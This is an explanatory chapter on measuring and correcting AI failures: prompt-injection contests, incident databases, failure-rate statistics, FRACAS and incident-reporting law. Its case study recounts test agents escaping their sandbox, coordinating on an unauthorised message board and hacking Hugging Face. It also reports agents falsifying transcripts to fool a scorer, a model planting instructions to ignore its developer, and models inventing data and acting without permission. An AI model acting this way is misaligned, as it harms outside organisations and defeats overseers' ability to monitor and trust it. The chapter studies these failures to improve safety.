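Developers can't hire every kind of attacker, but an open competition can bring in people with different skills and habits. It also pays them for success, whereas a developer's own staff may be relieved to find nothing. Competitions are also a good way to find attacks that no program has found. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers succeeded in every contest scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

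Repeating a competition keeps its results current. Gray Swan held six rounds of its prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The bounty targets agents in software that customers use, which makes its results more relevant than those from simulated workplaces.

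Prizes attract only people who would rather have the prize than use the attack. Someone who can empty a company's accounts has little reason to report the method for a few thousand dollars, so a competition with few successful attacks doesn't show that serious criminals would fail. Participants also favour targets with larger prizes, so a behaviour with a small prize may look secure because few people tried to trigger it. Organisers should therefore publish the number of attempts and hours spent on each target alongside the number of successes.

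If the organisers publish all the attacks afterwards, they help criminals and give developers a fixed list to train against, which recreates the problem of stock attacks. For this reason, Zou and colleagues planned to keep their leaderboard private and refresh it with new competitions. A programmer can often remove a software bug for good, but a model that has learned to resist one attack may still fail against a variation of it. A sponsor that pays for an attack should therefore also pay people to attack the repaired system.

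## Incident databases and failure rates

Stress tests and competitions show how a system can fail. To learn how AI systems have failed in use, researchers mostly turn to public incident databases, which draw on news stories, court filings and security reports. These databases are useful for identifying kinds of failure, but they can't show how often they happen because nobody records the uses in which nothing went wrong.

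### How an event becomes a record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to send in reports and editors to check them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harming or nearly harming people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. Editors normally leave out service outages, errors that a developer caught in testing, and security demonstrations that hurt nobody.

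The database assigns each incident one number, however many articles cover it. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an almost entirely automatic monitor, which its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident is an event that has led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly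 lead to one of these.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has human editors and covers disputes as well as harm, and simple algorithms as well as AI. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label incidents reported in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by type of risk and severity of harm. It does not collect events itself.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the five, covers only agents and similar systems. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates, which left 487 records after they merged duplicates. Each record needs a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The registry includes security demonstrations that hurt nobody, but leaves out deepfakes and jailbreaks that produce only text.

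| Database | What it collects | Who or what decides | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm and near misses | Human editors | 1,460 incidents, mid-2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, mid-2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | Human editors | 1,478 entries in a 2026 research dataset |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AIID incidents with added labels | AIID editors, then a language model | Same incidents as the AIID |
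| Agent Incident Registry | Agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses | One curator and a second reviewer | 487 records, 5 September 2026 |

The first two sizes come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The AIAAIC figure is the number of entries used in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), and the full collection is probably larger.

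The databases also differ in what they record. The AIID's basic fields cover the date, the system, its developer, the organisation or person using it, and the harmed parties. Krawczyk and colleagues found that these were filled in for nearly every incident, but the optional fields for causes and types of harm were often empty. In the OECD's monitor, a language model fills in the fields and explains its choice. For example, a May 2026 entry about fake sexual images of students in Vietnam rates the system's autonomy and gives a machine-written reason for calling the event an incident.

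The agent registry has fields for what triggered the event, how independently the agent acted and which safeguard failed, but public sources often lack the information to fill them. For 390 of the 487 records, they don't show how the safeguards performed, and they don't establish what access the agent had to its tools for any record.

### One deletion, five records

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Under the AIID's rules, this is one incident with Replit as the developer, and Replit's later decision to separate development databases from live ones is a response to the same incident. The MIT tracker would copy this record and add its own labels.

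The OECD's monitor would probably classify the deletion as an incident because Lemkin lost data. But it adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. An interview with Lemkin two weeks afterwards could produce a second entry. An AIAAIC editor would write a summary and note the sector, the country and the consequences. *Why We Need to Know More* compared the fields of AIAAIC, the AIID and a third collection in 2022. At the time, AIAAIC gave only the year of an event, which would make it hard to match the deletion to a particular version of the agent.

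Kumar and colleagues record the deletion as real harm by a "semi-autonomous" system. The agent ran several destructive commands without asking about each one, but it was working on a task Lemkin had given it.

The databases differ more over a case without a victim. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything in it. Kumar and colleagues include this in their registry as a demonstrated weakness. It would be a hazard under the OECD's definition and an "issue", the AIID's term for a danger that has not yet led to an event. Counting both cases would give two agent incidents in the registry and one in the AIID.

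### What gets left out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harmful event and a database entry. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and tell someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining events passed each step, only 1 in 64 would reach the database.

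Incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries. Journalists are likely to cover an agent that deletes a company's database. An agent that wrongly refuses one refund in fifty may do more damage in total, but each customer sees only a single refusal and has no reason to call a journalist. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn that a lack of records for a country or an industry is not evidence that it has no incidents.

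A few sources can also supply a large share of the entries. Of the 5,866 submissions to the AIID that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. If several of the busiest lost interest, the yearly count could fall without any change in the world. The agent registry's largest source is a single research website. In the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24 percent involved real harm. Without that website the share is 31 percent, and without the ten largest sources it is 40 percent. (Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry shows.)

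Selection can even create a misleading pattern. In the same 336 records, real harm occurred in 54 percent of cases with fully autonomous agents and 8 percent of cases with assistants. This difference mostly reflects who reported the cases. Security researchers who reported or demonstrated a weakness, which rarely harms anyone, supplied 76 of the 83 records about assistants but only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. More autonomous agents may well be more dangerous, but we can't tell from these records.

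Public attention also moves from one subject to another. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share, some a shrinking share, and some come and go. A theme's share may shrink because the problem has eased or because editors have lost interest.

Researchers can still learn a lot from these records without calculating failure rates. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) acknowledges that sampling bias heavily affects the AIID's statistics, and instead compares similar incidents to see why developers responded to some and not others. Kumar and colleagues looked for gaps in tests by comparing their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt injection tests for agents. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. A developer who tested only with InjecAgent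 would not test for failures like the Replit case.

### More incidents, or more use

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures recorded.

The AIID lists fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 for 2025, according to Globaia, which takes the figures from Stanford's AI Index. If the use of AI and the share of failures recorded had both doubled, the count would have quadrupled with no change in the failure rate. Nobody has measured either of these for AI as a whole, so the rise in the count doesn't show whether the failure rate rose or fell.

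Percentages of the total can also mislead, because a category's share can fall while its number of incidents rises. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* reports that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The fall may reflect growth in other kinds of incidents rather than better reliability, since fraud made up a growing share over the same years, and image, voice and video generators came to account for about half of all incidents. If malfunctions account for 40 of 90 incidents in one year and 100 of 362 a few years later, their share falls from 44 to 28 percent while their number more than doubles.

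A language model assigned these labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared them with human reviewers' labels on ten incidents. Even if the labels agreed on all ten, the model could still be mislabeling one incident in four overall.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm by asking how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when people in the US sought support. Matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

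They then estimated the totals from figures on chatbot use and from OpenAI's data on its own users and models.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

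On these estimates, total harm rose while the risk per conversation fell. This is a useful demonstration of the method, but the evidence for the falling rate is indirect. The researchers calculated the second row by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests, so the fall comes from newer models doing better in those tests. Nobody observed it in real conversations. OpenAI had also chosen difficult conversations for the tests, so the true shares were probably lower in both years. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while the rate fell at 59 percent, and that both rose at 10 percent. In the remaining cases, the trend was too uncertain to classify.

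### Disengagements per mile

Self-driving cars have much better records of use, because California required companies testing them to report their mileage. The companies also had to report each disengagement, which is when a car leaves autonomous mode, often because the safety driver takes over. Pan and colleagues analysed four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month (95% interval) |
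|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, but its cars had driven so little that its rate was seven times Waymo's.

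To find out whether each company was improving, Pan and colleagues fitted a Poisson model, the standard model for counts of events that occur independently. For each company, the expected number of disengagements in month t is

miles driven that month × exp(α + βt).

Here exp(α) is the rate at the start, and β shows how the rate changes. If β is zero, a company that doubles its mileage should have twice as many disengagements. If β is negative, the rate per mile is falling, which is called reliability growth. Cruise's β was −0.072, so its rate was multiplied by exp(−0.072), or about 0.93, each month. If that trend held over the whole period, the rate fell by about four fifths.

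The model also has to allow for chance. In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so its monthly counts should typically have been within about three (the square root of nine) of the expected number. Real counts are often overdispersed, meaning they vary more than this, because bad weather or a faulty software update can cause many disengagements at once. To measure overdispersion, Pan and colleagues squared the gap between each month's actual and expected count, divided it by the expected count, and averaged the results, with a small correction for the number of quantities estimated. A Poisson process gives about 1. Cruise and Zoox were close to 1, at 1.09 and 1.12, but Waymo had 2.03 and Pony AI 2.99.

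Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the standard error of β, its typical error due to chance, by the square root of the overdispersion. This raised Waymo's standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. Waymo's β of −0.021 was 1.9 standard errors from zero before the correction, just short of the usual threshold of about two, and 1.3 after it, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance. The β values for Cruise and Pony AI were still 6 and 3.5 standard errors from zero.

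Waymo may still have been improving, because the interval includes a fall of 5 percent a month, which would have cut the rate by about 70 percent over the two years. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. They also point out that their correction widens the margin of error without explaining the extra variation. A company that moved its cars to easier streets would show the same falling rate as one that had improved its software.

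Disengagements are also a poor proxy for crashes. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, so a company can lower its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which may make testing more dangerous. If a car runs a red light and nobody takes over, no disengagement is recorded. Many takeovers don't prevent a crash, because the car would have coped without them. The measure also loses its usual meaning when a car has no safety driver.

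### Waymo's crash record

For driverless cars, companies and regulators can count crashes directly. In November 2026 Fortune reported on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

Waymo estimates human drivers' crash rate from police crash records and traffic estimates for the areas where it operates. It adjusts for crashes not reported to the police and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison would be unfair without the second adjustment, because a mile in a busy city centre is riskier than one in a quiet suburb.

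Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Even at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 208 injuries in 270 million miles, and an 82 percent reduction would leave about 37.

The choice of benchmark matters more. If Waymo raised the human rate by half to allow for unreported crashes, removing that correction would put its cars at 27 percent of the human rate instead of 18, a reduction of 73 percent. The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. If a sober driver in a modern car has half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's rate would be 64 percent lower than that driver's. Changes of this size would weaken the result but not reverse it.

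A company analysing its own safety has an interest in the outcome, so it matters how much of the work outsiders can repeat. They can check Waymo's crashes against reports to the federal regulator, but they rely on the company for the mileage.

The injury figure also can't be extended to deaths. At the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's study, one would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The total also combines several years of driving and many software versions, so it is strong evidence about Waymo's past fleet on the roads it used but weaker evidence about next month's software in a new city.

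### What an agent would have to log

Nobody can yet do this analysis for AI agents in general because there are no public records of their use, but a company could do it for its own agents. Pan and colleagues suggest counting events such as an unsafe tool call or the use of outdated information from memory. The company would log every task, including successful ones, with the number of tool calls or hours of work. Each entry would also need the versions of the model and its software, the documents and memory the agent used, the permissions it had, and any action by a person. After a failure, the company would add the failure's severity and any repairs to the system. The company could hide customers' private details as long as enough remained to reconstruct what happened.

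Suppose the shop's refund agent has 30 failures in 15,000 tool calls, and a new version has 40 failures in 40,000 calls. The count has risen, but the rate has halved, from 2 to 1 per 1,000 calls. If failures occur independently, the 95 percent interval for the new rate runs from 31 to 80 percent of the old one, so the improvement is probably real. If failures come in clusters and the overdispersion is 3, as it nearly was for Pony AI, the interval widens to between 22 and 113 percent. In that case, the shop should collect more data before it gives the agent more freedom.

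A failure rate also depends on the unit of exposure. If one agent needs 5 tool calls for a refund and another needs 20, and each gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, the second has a quarter of the first's failure rate per call, though customers would notice no difference. A shop comparing the two agents should therefore measure failures per refund. Failures per call are more useful for finding out which tool causes trouble.

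Finally, a log contains only the failures that a person or a monitor detects. If the shop installs a better monitor on the same day as the new version, recorded failures may rise even if the new version fails less often. The staff could separate the two effects by running the new monitor over the old version's logs, if they had kept enough detail.

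## Investigating, reporting and correcting failures

A log like the shop's shows how often an agent fails. Engineers use a routine called FRACAS to report, analyse and correct failures so that they don't happen again. The US military published a standard for it in 1985.

### The FRACAS loop

Suppose the shop's refund agent pays one customer twice.

1. Somebody records the failure: what happened, when, under what conditions and on which version of the system.
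2. An engineer confirms it, if possible by reproducing it. On a copy of the system, the double payment recurs in 5 of 100 replays, always after the payment service is slow to reply.
3. The engineer looks for the cause. "The agent made a mistake" is not a cause that anyone can repair. In this case, the agent took a slow reply for a failed payment and tried again, and the payment tool accepted a second refund for the same order. The engineer also searches old records, because three clerks may each have dismissed a double payment as a fluke.
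4. The team chooses a correction and makes it.
5. The team tests the correction, then watches the system in service.
6. A review board closes the record once it has seen the evidence from step 5. Until then the failure stays open, even if nobody has seen it again.

Teams in a hurry tend to skip steps 3 and 5. Restarting a system often makes the symptom disappear, which removes the pressure to investigate.

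### Retraining, permissions and policy

The shop could repair this failure in three ways, and each needs a different check. It could retrain the agent on examples of slow payments, narrow the agent's permissions so that the payment tool blocks a second refund on any order, or require a clerk to approve every refund that follows a slow reply.

The limit on the payment tool is the easiest to test. An engineer sends the tool two refund requests for one order, without involving the model, and checks whether it rejects the second. The tool is ordinary software, so it should reject the second request no matter what the agent does. But the limit also stops the agent from refunding the second item when a customer returns two items from one order on different days.

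Retraining changes how likely the agent is to fail, so the check has to be statistical. To rule out the old failure rate of 5 percent, the team needs 59 clean replays, and those cover only this one request. The team should also test slow payments in other requests that were not in the training data, and rerun the original functional test in case retraining broke something else.

Service data take longer to show whether a repair worked. If the agent made 6 double payments in 12,000 refunds before the repair, the team needs about 6,000 refunds with no double payments to be 95 percent confident that the rate has fallen. A first month without any may therefore be weak evidence that it has.

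A new policy works only if people follow it, so safety engineers generally prefer a physical or technical barrier to a rule. The manager could test this by staging a slow payment on a busy Saturday and seeing whether the clerk reads the request or just clicks "approve".

### What aviation adds

FRACAS works within one organisation, but the same fault may later harm another organisation's customers. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

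In 1976, the United States responded with a national system for reporting near misses, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

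A third body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It cannot make rules or impose fines, and since 1975 it has been independent of the department that contains the FAA. That independence matters when the regulator may share the blame, as in the TWA case, where the board had to judge the conduct of the FAA's air traffic controllers. US law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the facts it collects.

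Other industries have copied parts of this arrangement. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and treats near misses as incidents. AI has no equivalent of the independent board, so when a serious failure occurred in 2026, the company responsible led the investigation.

### The Hugging Face incident

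In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including one it never meant to release. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed chronology.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
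| 27 June | An alert flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage, and responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not know |
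| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had had an intruder | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the test |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion | It told Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st |

OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI about an attacker it could not identify, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

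The alert on 27 June is the most troubling entry because it came two weeks before the break-in and the run continued anyway. The responders had worked out which test was causing the activity and that its agents were using an internal service as a message board.

On 5 July, the staff repaired the service without establishing why agents had attacked it. They closed the known routes, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. About 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had reached the internet again. In FRACAS terms, OpenAI recorded the failure, confirmed it and made a correction, but resumed full testing without evidence that the correction had worked. A short, closely observed trial run might have provided that evidence.

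This is easier to see in hindsight. On-call staff deal with many alerts, most of them harmless, and the late-May sighting had come from a different team. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

The later investigation did look for causes. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI noted that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. This 22 percent of the tasks accounted for 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, which suggests that agents with no legitimate way to succeed drove much of the activity. OpenAI could test this explanation by rerunning the evaluation in a secure setting, either without those tasks or with a way for agents to give up.

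OpenAI's corrections include all three kinds of repair. It is extending its training against unauthorised actions, it has cut the test systems' access to networks and shared credentials, and it has changed its policy on alerts. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, a rule that directly addresses the decision of 27 June.

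The company also says its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from the same incident. Earlier detection would also have achieved little if staff had again let the run continue. A surprise night-time drill with a different kind of staged misbehaviour would test both the monitor and the staff.

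### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days at OpenAI's offices, during which they received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

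They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not investigators. But investigators rely on transcripts too, so developers need to keep logs where the agents cannot alter them.

The review by Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned corrections. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company could remove any non-public information from the review, but the reviewers could state whether it had removed anything important. They said it had not, except where they noted it.

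*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called these limits terrifying. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the reviewers had no access to the model behind most of the activity and apparently could not run experiments on it. Without experiments, reviewers can describe what agents did and read their stated reasons, but cannot test whether changing one condition stops the behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the reviewers return for more information.

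Wijk and colleagues think the exercise set an excellent precedent, and it gave the public much more than a company's own account would have. But OpenAI chose to allow it and agreed its terms, whereas an airline can't choose whether the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash.

### More disclosures, and three clocks

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

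- An unreleased model put instructions to ignore its developer's messages into summaries that it wrote for its own later use. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model searched for other people's exposed access keys, then made up earnings figures it could not find.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public websites on two occasions without asking the user.
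- Models in separate training runs exchanged answers through an internal service.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public websites, despite instructions to use only local files.

In Anthropic's best-known disclosure, it asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models hacked three organisations during tests (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

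Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Detecting the tip took about two months, and reporting it took perhaps two weeks at most. The time between the private report and public disclosure also matters to other developers whose models might have the same fault.

Other companies have been slow at different stages. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI knew for a month that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal before it told the government, which it did by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

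These disclosures don't show which company's models misbehave most, because a developer that searches its logs carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search them.

### What companies have to report

The table shows the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | Not required |
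| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one with death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency services office; a suitable public authority for urgent cases | Only a model's deception of its developer that raises catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | A new state office, DIGIT | As in California |
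| White House task force | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues | Immediately, though no law requires it | Federal government | Covered by separate voluntary guidance |
| OpenAI's own policy | Misbehaviour that staff flag and reviewers select for disclosure | 6 business days, or 12 after a minor investigation; longer for complex cases | The public | Possible, at OpenAI's discretion |

From January, Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours, under a definition close to California's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy, and says the state still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

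The federal process is the least settled. After Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems, the White House told developers to report such events (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). The task force then held its first formal meeting on 15 October and assigned one of its leaders, Emil Michael, to design a reporting system. Attendees discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027.

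The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much wider trigger. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The guidance also recommends most of the FRACAS loop, including preserving evidence, finding root causes and strengthening controls before a system resumes work.

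What triggers a report matters more than the deadline for making it. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet their threshold, and Fischer and Presta think no escape so far has clearly met the American states' definition. If California's law had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report, and it went public within a day of making the connection. A 72-hour limit would not have brought the false police tip to light sooner either, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it for two months. A deadline that starts at discovery can even favour a company that monitors its models badly.

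By contrast, the agents' activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, would probably have counted as a control incident under the federal guidance. Reporting it to the federal government might not have led anyone to act in time. The advice to strengthen controls before resuming work could have made more difference, since OpenAI restarted its tests two days after the second alert.

Lawyers disagree about whether EU rules required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta say that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the attack because it caused none of the listed harms. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report it, though similar incidents in future may fall outside the rules. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents,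 but it is not binding. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which found the notification insufficient. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month.

### Proposals for wider reporting

In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI published seven proposals for changing these rules in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*:

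1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to correct failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

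The Hugging Face record supports most of the list. The early warnings were near misses in a test, so a rule limited to harm from released products would not have covered them. Better tracing might have saved Hugging Face from spending days investigating an intruder it could not identify. The repair of 5 July shows why somebody should check that a correction works.

One objection to reporting near misses is that officials could receive too many reports. If a developer runs a million agent tests a month and its monitors flag one in a thousand, it will have 1,000 possible near misses to report each month. Officials who receive them all may overlook an important one, as on-call staff can when they get too many alerts. NASA handles roughly 100,000 confidential aviation reports a year, but it has experienced analysts to screen them and decades of practice.

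The volume of reports is manageable if the law treats serious and lesser events differently. Developers could file a full report when only luck or an unplanned intervention prevented harm, and send monthly counts of lesser events and of tests run. The counts would also give officials the exposure figures that public incident databases lack. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) similarly favours combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

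The threshold would still need clear wording. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that transparency will be unreliable until the field has standards for what an incident report contains. They also point out that developers of downloadable models often cannot see what happens after release, so the duty to report should extend to the companies that deploy those models.

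Liability is harder to deal with. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report what a company knew and when. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. The usual answer is a safe harbour, which *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already proposed for liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

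Aviation's example supports only a narrow waiver for those who report failures. It protects an individual pilot from a penalty for an honest mistake, but does not protect the airline from lawsuits by crash victims' families. A company that could escape all liability by filing a form would have less reason to prevent harm. A better rule would keep the report itself out of court but let victims prove the same facts from logs and witnesses, which is close to how US courts treat accident investigations. An engineer who reports a problem against the employer's wishes is a closer match for the pilot than the company is. OpenAI lets staff appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them, but an outside channel would be more useful when the leaders themselves object.

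The White House may already be moving towards a safe harbour. In mid-November, the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. Advice to federal agencies would not stop private lawsuits or state regulators.

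Companies also worry about confidentiality, sometimes with good reason. A detailed report can give attackers a method that still works elsewhere, so developers should tell the maker of the faulty software first and publish after the repair. OpenAI took the first step on 6 July by reporting a flaw to the supplier of its internal service. Removing names from reports, as NASA does in aviation, will help less in AI. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, a reader could often guess which developer had filed a report.

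Some critics think the recent failures have been misdiagnosed. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that they came from badly built test environments, and that security standards several years old would have prevented them. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts say the same about many of the incidents. OpenAI's corrections lend this view some support, since they included denying network access by default and removing shared credentials, which are ordinary precautions.

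Weak security explains only some of these failures, however. Tighter control of networks and shared services could probably have stopped four of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, or at least the unauthorised access and sharing in them. It would not have stopped a model from inventing data or writing itself instructions to ignore its developer. OpenAI says the agents in July used previously unknown flaws, which checks against a list of known flaws would have missed, although stricter isolation might have limited the damage. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both weak controls and models that had advanced faster than expected.

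Thallam's diagnosis is also compatible with mandatory reporting, which he thinks Congress could plausibly introduce. If several laboratories are making the same basic security mistake, an incident report from one is an easy way for the others to find out.

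## Combining the evidence in a reliability case

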